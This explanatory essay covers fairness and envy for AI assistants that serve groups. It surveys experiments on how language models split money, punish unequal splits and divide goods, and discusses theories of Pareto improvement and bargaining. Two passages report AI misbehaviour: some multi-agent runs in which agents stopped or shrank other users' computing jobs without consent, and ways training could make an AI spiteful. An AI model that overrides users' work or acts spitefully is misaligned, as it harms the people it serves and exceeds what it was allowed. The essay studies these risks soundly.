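Estimates vary of how much of the objection depends on someone's intentions. Removing the proposer's choice eliminated about 60% of refusals in the experiment by Falk and colleagues. Leaving the outcome to chance reduced retaliation by about 80% in Offerman's experiment, but eliminated only a quarter of refusals of €3 among Dutch participants. The meta-analysis that Fehr and Charness cite falls between these results. Its average α was 0.727 in games where people respond to each other and 63% lower, at 0.266, in dictator games, though the two kinds of game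 also differ in other ways.

In the Dutch data, more than half of the people who refused €3 from the computer also refused at least one offer that would have put them well ahead, so envy alone can't explain their choices. As a rough estimate, about a quarter of the refusals of €3 from a person reflect the proposer's intentions. A little over 40% come from people who reject large gaps in either direction, and roughly 30% come from people who object only to being behind. Envious people would mainly fall in the last group, but so would people who believe in equality and apply the principle only when it suits them.

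## Whether an AI can tell envy from other motives, and how current models divide

An AI has to know how envious Bob is before it can ignore his envy or give it a particular weight. Experiments can estimate how common a motive is in a group, but finding out what motivates one person is much harder. Even after watching Bob make thousands of choices, the AI may not be able to tell how envious he is.

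### Different Bobs, same choices

In Russell's linear model, Bob's utility puts a weight of 1 + E + P on his own well-being and C − E − P on Alice's, where C is how much he cares about her, E is his envy and P is his pride. Doubling both weights would change none of his choices, even between gambles. His choices therefore reveal only the ratio of the two weights:

r = (C − E − P) / (1 + E + P)

One number can't determine three unknowns. The table shows four versions of Bob, all with no pride and the same ratio. The last column uses the earlier example in which the AI divides 100 hours of its time, Alice is selfish, and the AI ignores envy and malice but counts kindness.

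| Bob | C | E | r | Hours the AI should give Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 50 |
| Envious | 0 | 0.25 | −0.2 | 50 |
| Kind but envious | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 55 |
| Very kind and very envious | 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | 62 |

All four Bobs are indifferent to the plan, because Bob's gain of 1 unit balances 0.2 times Alice's gain of 5. If the plan gave her 11 units, all four would refuse it. But they differ a great deal once the AI removes their envy. The second Bob then cares nothing for Alice, so he would give up nothing for her. The third would give up 1 unit to give her 6, since he values those 6 units at 1.2 of his own.

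To apply Harsanyi's filter, an AI therefore needs information that Bob's choices don't contain. An AI that counts every preference has the same problem, because the sum of utilities depends on the size of Bob's weights as well as their ratio. An AI using Dworkin's broader filter, which drops kindness along with envy, gives Alice 50 hours in every case, so it never has to tell the four Bobs apart, though it still has to measure each person's own well-being.

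### Evidence that could separate them

If envy stops once Bob is ahead of Alice, as it does in Fehr and Schmidt's function, the choices he makes when ahead could help an AI tell envy from other motives, because only C and P affect them. The merely envious Bob would then give Alice nothing, the kind but envious one would give up 1 unit to give her 6, and the malicious one would still accept a loss to hold her back. These choices wouldn't help if Russell's formula were exactly right, because its envy term works the same way whether Bob is ahead or behind. Pride could also mislead the AI, since a Bob with C = 0.5 and P = 0.25 has a ratio of 0.2 when he is ahead, the same as a Bob with C = 0.2 and no pride.

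The AI could also vary the cause of the gap, as the experiments with random offers did, to find out how much of Bob's objection comes from how Alice treated him.

Asking Bob for his reasons is easier, but he may be ashamed of his envy, or may have convinced himself that his objection is a matter of principle. The AI can check his stated reasons against his choices. If he says that everyone should get the same, he should also object to a plan that gives him 10 units and Alice 6.

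Asking Bob again a week later, after he has thought about the plan from Alice's side, might also help. An objection he has dropped was probably not a settled conviction, though one he keeps could still be envy. The AI would have to be careful not to talk him out of a fair complaint. Many people would also dislike an office assistant that kept testing how they felt about their colleagues.

### What raters' comparisons leave out

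Developers of language models usually have much less to go on than this, because their raters compare two pieces of text rather than two distributions of well-being among people they know. If a rater prefers an answer that advises the cooperative to reject the plan, the training data don't show whether the rater identified with Bob, thought the gap was unjust or found the other answer badly written.

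A second comparison from each rater can reveal how unequally people benefit, because it shows which opinions go together. If people are nearly indifferent, their two choices will be almost unrelated, but if they are split into opposing camps, the first choice predicts the second. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that a single comparison also works if people grade how strongly they prefer an answer. Halpern and colleagues add that the time someone takes to choose can indicate how strong a preference is. A developer could use these methods to learn how much each person likes an answer, but not whether envy is the reason.

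Pairwise comparisons can fail to show that someone cares about equality. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider a rule that assigns two goods to two people. Someone who cares about equality wants each person to get one, so her choice of who should get the first good depends on who will get the second. If a survey asks about the first good without mentioning the second, her concern for equality favours neither person. Flanigan and Si prove that in cases like this, no number of such comparisons can reveal that she cares about equality.

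If she also thinks Alice would make slightly better use of each good, she will tend to choose Alice both times. A system that learns from her answers will give Alice everything, which may be the result she most wanted to avoid. A shared assistant could make the same mistake over a year of small decisions that each look reasonable on their own. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly about their priorities and letting them say when they can't decide. Their model describes one person's views about fairly simple decisions, but they argue that the problem applies wherever developers use such comparisons to learn people's values, including with language models.

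### How an AI could become spiteful itself

Besides having to recognise Bob's motives, the AI could acquire similar motives of its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This definition includes vengefulness and hostility towards particular groups.

Competition during training is one possible source of spite. If developers train several agents together and keep whichever scores highest, an agent can win by lowering the others' scores. An agent may also get its way without a fight if its opponents know it will accept heavy losses to hurt them, so training could favour agents that really are this spiteful.

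An AI could also learn spite from people. If it is trained to imitate someone who often retaliates for no benefit, it could reproduce that behaviour simply by wanting to retaliate. The Center thinks that a general wish to harm others is rare in humans but that a desire to punish wrongdoers is ubiquitous. It also points to concern for honour or status, and to negotiators' habit of assuming that one side's gain must be the other's loss. A model trained on human behaviour may therefore be more likely to pick up rivalry and revenge than sadism. An AI might also learn a sensible habit of punishing cheats and then apply it too widely.

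The Center suggests filtering feedback, judging agents by their own scores instead of their rank, rewarding them for benefiting others, and searching for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour so that training can discourage it. Developers could also replace zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and instruct people who give demonstrations to avoid needless retaliation.

But the Center also wants AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, so developers would need a test that separates spite from justified punishment. That is much the same problem as telling Bob's envy from his resentment. The Center's argument is about what could happen in training, and the Center is not confident that these measures would work on an AI whose alignment had otherwise failed.

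### Dividing a fixed sum

Researchers have given language models many of the games they first used with people. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, divide money with another participant. The researchers used ten neutral wordings and repeated each ten times. Most models usually split the money evenly, whereas people keep more than two thirds on average.

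Small changes to the prompt could matter a great deal. Gemini was much more generous when the prompt said "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin". Longer standing instructions, such as those DeepSeek writes for its own assistant, made several models more generous but had little effect on Claude.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found a similar default in the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which gave away 46.4% of the money. The model gave away 49.1% when the prompt described the decider as "generous" and 22.1% when that one word was changed to "selfish". People give away about 28% on average.

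Zhang and colleagues also adjusted activity inside the model that they had linked to generous choices. This made the model give more in the dictator game, but it also raised the lowest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game. A developer who makes a model more generous might therefore also make it less willing to accept a gain smaller than someone else's.

The models' even splits are closer to what people call appropriate than to what people do. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated a dictator's choice as steadily more appropriate as the amount given increased from nothing to 5 units, but their ratings fell for gifts of 6 or 7. The total in these games is fixed, so one person's gain is the other's loss, and the results don't show whether a model would accept a plan that benefits everyone unequally.

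### Punishing an uneven split

The ultimatum game comes closer, because a refusal leaves both players with nothing. According to *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's model Gemma accepted any positive offer. The paper estimates Gemma's aversion to being behind (α) at 0.454 and its aversion to being ahead (β) at 0.542, the reverse of the usual order in people. But an α of 0.454 implies refusing offers below about 24% of the total, and Gemma refused none. It would probably accept Bob's 6 units, since its actual choices are better evidence than the estimated α.

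Models can be much harsher when they judge a division between others. In *Outraged AI* (2025), Liu, Dai and colleagues compared four models, GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, with about 1,000 people. One player divided 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points could then reduce the divider's points to zero by giving up between 0 and 9 points, depending on the round.

The models punished more often than people did and were less sensitive to the cost. People punished more as the division became more unequal, but the models' punishment jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high. Punishing a 16–14 split leaves the players with 0 and 14, so the gap grows from 2 points to 14. A wish to reduce inequality can't explain punishing that split, though a strict rule against unequal offers could. Asking the models to report their emotions first made them punish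 even more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost and behaved more like people.

### When a model could gain but fall behind

One experiment gave models almost exactly Bob's choice. For *neuralFOMO* (2025), Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues told each of eight models that it was taking part in an evaluation alongside another model, and let it choose how many points each would get:

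| Option | The model choosing | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −5 |

Option A gives the chooser 1 more point than B and the other model 5 more, the same gains the plan offers Bob and Alice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time, including after they learned who was ahead and what the other model had picked. In the linear model, choosing B requires a ratio of −0.2 or lower.

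This doesn't show that either model is envious. The prompts described a competition, in which falling behind can mean losing. Claude's explanation mentioned both the benefit to the two models and its own "competitive edge". Ramamoorthy and colleagues also had trouble classifying the motives. They describe Mistral Small as consistently cooperative, although it also reliably chose B. They list GPT-5 mini's explanation as an example of non-envious reasoning, although the model rejected A partly because the other model would gain more. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have chosen differently.

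A more recent study, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), compared models with people directly. It used answers from 150 people who had imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure, and models as recent as GPT-5.6 Terra answered the same questions. In some questions, they judged whether their pirate's share was acceptable, and in others they could swap it for another pirate's.

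The models were far more likely than people to accept a swap that benefited both pirates, which suggests a model in Bob's place might accept the plan more readily than a person would. But unlike people, the models almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, so self-interest may explain much of the result. A swap that benefits both pirates also needn't benefit one much more than the other.

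Wording also affected the models whose reasoning Han and colleagues examined. When the question was about swapping, the models' reasoning mostly concerned their own gain. When it was about whether a share was acceptable, the reasoning compared that share with an equal one or with what the others got. Overall, the main models' answers matched people's between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra, at 61%, did worse than the much smaller Phi-4. Training two models on the human answers mostly made them give the most common answer, without reproducing people's disagreement.

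### When a model divides things between others

An AI that serves a group, by contrast, has no share of its own. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest way to divide goods among a few people. They gave each model each problem 100 times and compared the results with people's answers from an earlier study.

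In one problem, the best way to assign three goods gives three people goods that they value at 45, 40 and 45, with 5 units of money left over. Giving all the money to the second person leaves everyone with 45. People proposed this 55.1% of the time, GPT-4o 8%, Gemini 2% and the other two models never. But the models did take envy into account in two other problems, where they often left a good unassigned, as people did, because giving it to anyone would have made somebody prefer another person's share. This gave up a gain for one person that would have taken no goods from anyone else.

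GPT-4o and Claude rarely proposed an equal division when they had to devise their own, but they often chose one when they could pick from a list. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division from the list more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama hardly ever chose it, even from the list.

Lack of skill may explain part of this. The models tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, and often compared values incorrectly. They also gave different answers when Hosseini and Khanna changed the order in which the prompt listed people or goods. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may calculate better. Still, a cooperative that wants its assistant to consider equality might do well to have it list several plans before choosing one.

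### One agent for everyone, or one each

A group can also give each member a separate AI agent. Paliskara and colleagues compared this arrangement with a single agent acting for everyone, using 77 scenarios. The scenarios involved sharing a computing budget, merging software changes before a deadline, booking patients into a full clinic, or arranging group meals and trips. In each setting, a single Claude agent did better on average than separate agents. With the shared computing budget, Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 32% of the best possible value when one agent served everyone and 12% when each user had their own.

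Much of the trouble came from poor coordination, not rivalry. As teams sharing the budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the meal and travel scenarios, one user made a specific request, sometimes a generous one, such as paying more than an even share so that others could pay less. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request but often ordered before reading it.

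GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had a higher total than other runs of the same scenario, so an AI judged only by the total could learn to sacrifice one user's work for the others'.

To measure evenness, Paliskara and colleagues used an index that equals 1 when four users do equally well and 0.25 when only one of them gets anything. The plan that gives Bob 6 and Alice 10 would score about 0.94. But the index doesn't measure how well people do, so four users who each achieve 5% of what they wanted score 1, as do four who achieve everything. Opus 5's results were more even than Sonnet 5's, and it also achieved about twice the total, so the greater evenness didn't come just from making better-off users do worse.

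Separate agents can do well. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. These changes improved the total, but Paliskara and colleagues did not test whether users would accept a plan that helped them all unequally.

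### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that when Claude has several users, the business deploying it can specify whom to prioritise and give users authority over different matters, such as a project's design or its resources. The constitution also lists people's welfare, fairness and equality among the many values Claude should weigh, without ranking them. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set out whose instructions take priority and say that models should treat similar cases consistently and not favour people because of traits such as race or sex.

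Neither document sets a rule for gains that benefit everyone unequally, or explains how much weight a model should give to envy. If the cooperative's administrator told the assistant to maximise total output, or never to let one member get more than twice as much as another, it should generally comply under both documents. Without such an instruction, the model must use its own judgement, and the experiments suggest its answer could depend on the question's wording.

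## Better for everyone compared with what, and in whose judgement

An administrator who doesn't want to choose between theories of fairness could tell the cooperative's assistant to adopt only Pareto improvements, so that nobody has to lose for others to gain. To follow this rule, the assistant needs a baseline to compare each plan with, a measure of who is better off, and a point in time at which to judge. People can reasonably disagree about all three.

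### Choosing the baseline

So far, the baseline has been the present, where Bob and Alice each have 5 units of own well-being. The AI could instead compare plans with what would happen without it. Bob might fall to 4 units because the cooperative is losing customers, while Alice might rise to 7 by accepting a job offer elsewhere. A third possible baseline is an equal split of the 16 units they would have in total under plan X, which is 8 each. The table applies these baselines to plans X (6 for Bob, 10 for Alice), Y (6.5 and 7.5) and Z (5.5 and 12). The last two columns use the Nash product, and the final one also assumes that Bob and Alice can share X's 16 units however they like.

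| Baseline | Bob, Alice | Improvements | Highest product of gains | Shares of 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present | 5, 5 | X, Y, Z | X | 8, 8 |
| Without the AI | 4, 7 | X, Y, Z | Z | 6.5, 9.5 |
| Equal split | 8, 8 | None | None | 8, 8 |

Alice's job offer lets her demand 1.5 units more, although it doesn't change what the AI can produce or what Bob needs. The offer also changes which plans count as improvements. A plan that gave Bob 4.5 and Alice 9 would be better for both than a world without the AI, although Bob would be worse off than he is today. A plan that gave them 6.9 each would no longer qualify, because Alice could do better elsewhere.

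Comparing plans with an equal split favours Bob, who could refuse any plan that gives him less than 8 units. This is reasonable if the AI can divide the gains as it likes. But if Alice can't pass on enough of her gain for each to have 8, the AI would reject every plan and leave both of them at 5.

In a negotiation, each side's best alternative is what it would get without a deal. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies how two parties could share one machine. Critch warns that each party has a reason to exaggerate its best alternative. Alice could invent the job offer, for example. Critch also notes that a plan can be Pareto optimal (another term for Pareto efficient) even if it serves only one party. Checking that a plan improves on a baseline for both parties prevents this, but only if the baseline is fair.

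Using the present as the baseline isn't neutral either, because it protects whatever people already have, including anything they took unfairly. It also favours whichever plan the AI adopts first. From 5 units each, both X and Y are improvements. Once the AI has adopted X, it can't switch to Y, because Alice would lose 2.5 units. If it adopts Y first, it can't switch to X, because Bob would lose half a unit. Whoever sets the order in which the AI considers plans could therefore decide the result.

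### Would enormous gains make sharing easy?

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that disputes over shares matter less when the gains are very large. He calls a future "Paretotopian" if almost everyone would be better off in it than they are now and a wide range of people and groups would strongly prefer it. His argument relies on diminishing returns. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of someone's resources is worth the same to them, whether they start with $100,000 or $100 million.

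Suppose two countries each hold half of all resources, and the total then grows by 50%. A country that takes an even share gains 0.58 doublings of its resources. If it takes 90% instead, it gains 1.43 doublings, and the other country loses 1.74. If the total grows a thousandfold, an even share brings 9.97 doublings and a 90% share brings 10.81. Even the country left with 10% gains 7.64. Taking 90% instead of half therefore more than doubles a country's gain when the total grows by 50%, but adds less than 9% to it when the total grows a thousandfold.

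On a strictly logarithmic scale, taking a 90% share instead of an even one is worth just as much after a thousandfold expansion as before it, because the difference is 0.85 doublings in both cases. Drexler acknowledges this in a footnote and replies that most people would care far more about doubling their current wealth than about doubling a life-changing windfall. That is plausible, but it means the logarithmic scale can't support the argument alone.

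The risk of conflict provides better support. An attempt to take 90% would risk the whole gain if failure left both countries with what they have now. With 50% growth, the attempt would be worthwhile if it had at least a 41% chance of success. With thousandfold growth, it would need at least a 92% chance.

This works only if the countries make one decision about the whole expansion, as Drexler assumes. Seventeen rounds of 50% growth also compound to almost a thousandfold, but if the countries could fight over each round separately, they would face the weaker deterrent every time.

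### People who care mainly about rank

Drexler accepts that concern for relative status can limit cooperation, but expects large gains to reduce the problem somewhat. The rich could stay proportionally as far ahead as they are now while everyone enjoyed a high standard of living. Drexler considers a desire for power over others harder to satisfy, and argues that countries would need to be able to defend themselves against richer rivals.

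We can test this by subtracting part of the other country's gain from each country's own. With a weight of 0.5, for example, a country would value gaining one doubling as much as preventing the other from gaining two. The table shows how likely success would have to be before a country would try to take 90%, again if failure leaves both where they are now.

| Weight on the other's gain | 50% growth | Thousandfold growth |
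|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 92% |
| 0.16 | 29% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 25% |
| 1 | Any chance | Any chance |

Drexler's argument still holds when concern for rank is moderate. The weight of 0.16 matches the average in the survey by Bottan and colleagues. But at a weight of 1, only the ratio between the two countries matters, and growth can't improve that ratio for both. Luttmer's simplest comparison, in which neighbours' earnings mattered about as much as people's own, implies a weight close to 1. People who compete for power may also care more about rank than the average survey participant does.

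### When one person can block everything

A strict Pareto rule, unlike Drexler's definition, doesn't let anyone lose. Thomas Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) that in a large population, anything a powerful AI did would make things worse for someone, and so would doing nothing.

Suppose a third member of the cooperative, Carol, believes Alice deserves punishment for her religious views. Carol thinks an AI with the power to punish Alice has a duty to do so, and she would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty, whatever it offered her. Compared with having no AI, Alice is worse off if the AI punishes her, and Carol is worse off by her own overall preference if it doesn't. Carol would also object to an AI that did nothing, because it would be letting Alice go unpunished.

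Changing the baseline to a world where the AI exists but never acts would remove Carol's veto, because Alice already goes unpunished in that world. But someone who objects only to an AI that acts without punishing Alice would still have a veto. Few people may hold views this rigid, but a single one among billions could block any action that leaves Alice unpunished.

If extra cakes could outweigh Carol's hostility, the AI could get her to agree by giving her more. Suppose it can make 20 cakes for Carol and nine people she dislikes, and each cake one of them gets bothers her as much as losing one of her own. If each of the nine gets one cake and Carol gets 11, she gains the equivalent of two cakes. Everyone is better off, but Carol gets more than half the cakes because she is hostile.

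### Ways around the veto

The simplest reply is to filter out preferences like Carol's, as Harsanyi proposed and Russell suggests. Judged only by her own well-being, Carol loses nothing when the AI leaves Alice alone. But in a large population, some people would still lose in ordinary ways. A physiotherapist, for example, would lose patients if the AI found a cure for back pain. The AI would have to compensate such people or accept some losses.

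Bargaining can make the problem worse. In one proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want after reflection, a delegate bargains for each person, and the delegates assume that a lottery will decide if they can't agree. Cederborg shows that this favours people who want to hurt others. Suppose that in a group of ten, nine would give everyone 10 units if they won the lottery, while Bill would reduce everyone else to −100. Without a deal, each of the nine could expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 unit, so they would accept almost any deal that left them above −1. If Bill only wanted to leave them with nothing, they could expect 9 units without a deal, and he could demand much less.

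Majority rule removes Bill's advantage but could let a majority harm a minority. If 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer, a plan to make them suffer would win every vote. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cares won't risk a civil war to get its way, and constitutions limit what it can do. A sufficiently powerful AI could remove the risk of civil war. A 90% threshold would protect larger minorities but not the smallest ones, and it would let any group of more than 10% block a plan.

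Adding up utilities also has a weakness if the AI first rescales them so that everyone's scores have the same variance. Suppose there are a million options. After rescaling, someone who likes half of them and dislikes the rest would score the ones they like 2 points above the others. Someone obsessed with a single option would score it about 1,000 points above all the others, and could outvote almost 500 people of the first kind who disliked it. Cederborg argues that with enough options, one such person could outvote billions.

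Cederborg suggests giving each person meaningful influence over which goals concerning them the AI adopts. Alice would then have a say in whether the AI adopts the goal of punishing her. The post doesn't set out a complete design.

A commenter on the post objected that the first very capable AI systems are more likely to follow their developers' instructions than to serve all of humanity. Cederborg replied that people might later use such a system to build one that does serve everyone, and would still have to decide how it should combine their wishes. The cooperative's assistant can't punish anyone for their religion, so it has much less reason to worry about people like Carol. But a rule that required everyone's agreement would still let Bob veto a proposal out of envy.

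### Separate worlds for status seekers

If people can't agree on one world, an AI could perhaps give them separate ones. In an online exchange in 2021, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested that a good way of combining people's values should do at least as well as giving each person a private utopia, as isolated from others as that person wants. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, asked how this could work when competing for status is such a large part of people's lives.

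The objection is serious because status requires other people. If 100 people each want to lead a group of ten, they can form only ten groups, and the other 90 people will be disappointed. Kosoy answered that the AI could create new people to live in each world. Customers could not simulate existing people without their consent, but they could surround themselves with new people of low status. Kosoy agreed that this could be bad but still preferred it to human extinction.

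Whether this counts as a gain for everyone depends on who the baseline includes. If the new people are conscious, some of them will live as somebody's inferiors, and they had no say in the agreement. If they aren't conscious, a customer who wants real admiration won't get it. Bob might be dissatisfied either way, because he wants to keep up with Alice rather than rule over strangers.

Carol would also object to what happens in Alice's world. Kosoy proposed handling such preferences with two rounds of bargaining. In the first, the AI scores each outcome for Carol as if everyone else's experiences were exactly as she would like, so she gains nothing by threatening to interfere with them. The result becomes the baseline for a second round, which uses everyone's actual preferences.

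In the cooperative, the first round would treat Bob as if Alice were no further ahead than he wanted. He would then score X at 6 and the present at 5, so he would accept X. In the second round, his feelings would still carry some weight, because he could offer Alice something in return for narrowing the gap, but she would be protected because he couldn't threaten to take her back to 5.

People could still lie about what they want. Kosoy suggested giving everyone an AI lawyer to bargain for them, but Dai replied that a lawyer would have the same incentive as its client to call acceptable outcomes intolerable. If enough lawyers did this, they might fail to reach any agreement.

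### Sen's liberal paradox

Even when everyone prefers one outcome to another, that may not be a good reason to choose it. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) starts from the idea that some choices belong to the individual. If you want pink walls, or like to sleep on your back, society should let you, even if most people would prefer you didn't. Sen proved that no rule can always respect even a very weak version of this freedom and also follow the preferences everyone shares.

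His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people called Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would find it even better to make Prude read it. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
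- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

If each decides what he reads, Lewd reading the book ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it, so Lewd should get the book. Yet both would prefer that Prude read it.

If we judge by overall preferences, giving the book to Prude is therefore a Pareto improvement over giving it to Lewd. But Prude would have to read something he hates and Lewd would miss something he enjoys, so if we judge by each person's own well-being, both are better off if Lewd reads it. They prefer the opposite only because each cares so much about what the other reads. The paradox arises only when people have preferences about one another's private choices, so an AI that leaves out those preferences can respect both freedom and the Pareto principle.

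Some critics reply that freedom includes the right to make agreements. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to, and this would violate neither man's rights. An AI might arrange such a deal, but to enforce it, it would have to check that Prude was reading. Helping two people carry out an agreement they have made also differs from imposing the result because the AI has worked out that both would prefer it.

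### Is a fair lottery better than an unequal plan?

When a plan involves chance, it matters whether we judge it before or after the outcome is known. In 1967, Peter Diamond criticised Harsanyi's theorem with an example in which only one of two people can benefit. A planner could give the benefit to one of them or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If the benefit is worth 1 unit to either person and both have equal weight, the expected total is 1 unit either way, so Harsanyi's planner is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the other person a fair chance.

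Suppose the AI could toss a coin to choose between plan X and a reversed version that gave Bob 10 units and Alice 6. Each would expect 8 units. Bob might accept this even if he cares about the gap that remains after the toss. With the average α and β from the meta-analysis, he scores X at 4.13 and the reversed plan at 8.68, for an average of about 6.4. That is more than the 5 he gets if nothing changes, so he would accept the toss even though he would refuse X itself.

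If he loses, his score is back to 4.13 and he may wish he had refused. He could also ask for another toss, since that would again give both of them a fair chance. The lottery can settle the matter only if the AI treats the first result as final.

Here, the loser still has 6 units, so the toss improves both people's own well-being compared with today, whether judged before or after the toss. This isn't true of every fair lottery. Suppose the winner got 16 units and the loser 2. If Bob and Alice each judge by their own average well-being, both would prefer this lottery to a certain 8 units each, because its average is 9. But the loser would end up 3 units worse off than today. A cautious AI could require that nobody end up below today's level, but it would then have to turn down some gambles that everyone wanted to take.

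### Weights that follow the better forecaster

In Diamond's example, everyone agrees about the odds. When two people disagree about them, as in the earlier example of the cinema and the beach, each may expect to gain from a plan that can't benefit both. In Critch's example, a robot is about to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Half the cake is worth 20 to either of them, the whole cake 30, and no cake 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

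Alice and Bob could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an equal split. Critch proves that a robot can't match this result if it decides after seeing the cake and uses fixed weights for Alice's and Bob's utilities. If the weights are nearly equal, it splits the cake whatever the colour, and if they are very unequal, it favours the same person every time.

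Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, work out how the weights have to change. To be Pareto optimal by the standards of what people believe at the start, the AI must multiply each person's initial weight by the probability that person gave to what the AI has since observed. Suppose Bob gives rain a probability of 80%, Alice gives it 20%, and they start with equal weights. After rain, the weights are:

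Bob : Alice = 0.5 × 0.8 : 0.5 × 0.2 = 4 : 1

Bob expects rain, so he cares a lot in advance about what the AI will do if it rains. Alice cares more about what it will do if the day is dry. Each gives up influence in the case they consider unlikely in return for more in the case they expect.

If there are 100 hours of AI time and well-being is logarithmic, as in the earlier example, equal weights give Bob and Alice 50 hours each. After rain, Bob gets 80 hours and Alice gets 20. If they make the same forecasts for the next day and it rains again, the weights become 16 to 1, and Bob gets about 94 hours.

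Desai and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulation, where a program moved across a grid for two people with different goals. One person believed every move would succeed, while the other believed one in five would fail. The program first headed for the second person's goal, but turned towards the first person's after eight successful moves. Each success raised the first person's weight relative to the second's by a quarter, so eight raised it about sixfold.

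In another run, the first move failed. The first person had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover. Desai and colleagues also estimated that the losing person would expect much less from the program once the weights had shifted against them. They note that the losing side may then be tempted to end the cooperation.

### Does agreeing beforehand justify the gap?

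There is a case for holding Alice to the deal. She knew the terms, wanted the bet because she thought she would win, and would have had 80 hours if the day had been dry. If she could withdraw whenever she lost, Bob would have no reason to agree to such a bet, and neither would get the arrangement they wanted.

But their agreement is weaker evidence of a gain than it seems. Before they know the weather, Bob and Alice each consider the bet worth about 61 guaranteed hours. If the real chance of rain is 50%, it is worth only 40 to each of them, which is worse than an equal split. Whatever the real chance is, the bet is worth no more than 40 hours to at least one of them, so they both expect to gain only because at least one of them is wrong about the weather.

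If the AI has a better forecast than Alice or Bob, it should tell them before they agree. They might then stop disagreeing and have nothing to bet on. Critch assumes that each side knows what the other believes and still disagrees, but says this is unrealistic if one of them has seen evidence the other hasn't. If Bob had a private weather report, Alice could fairly say that she didn't understand what she was agreeing to.

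Predicting the weather well also doesn't give Bob a greater need for the AI's time. If the AI made decisions for many years, small differences in forecasting could build up until one person had nearly all the influence, and members who joined later would inherit an imbalance they never accepted. The cooperative could let members bet only part of their share. If each kept at least 40 hours, Alice could lose at most 10 hours by being wrong, and the AI could still honour the bet.
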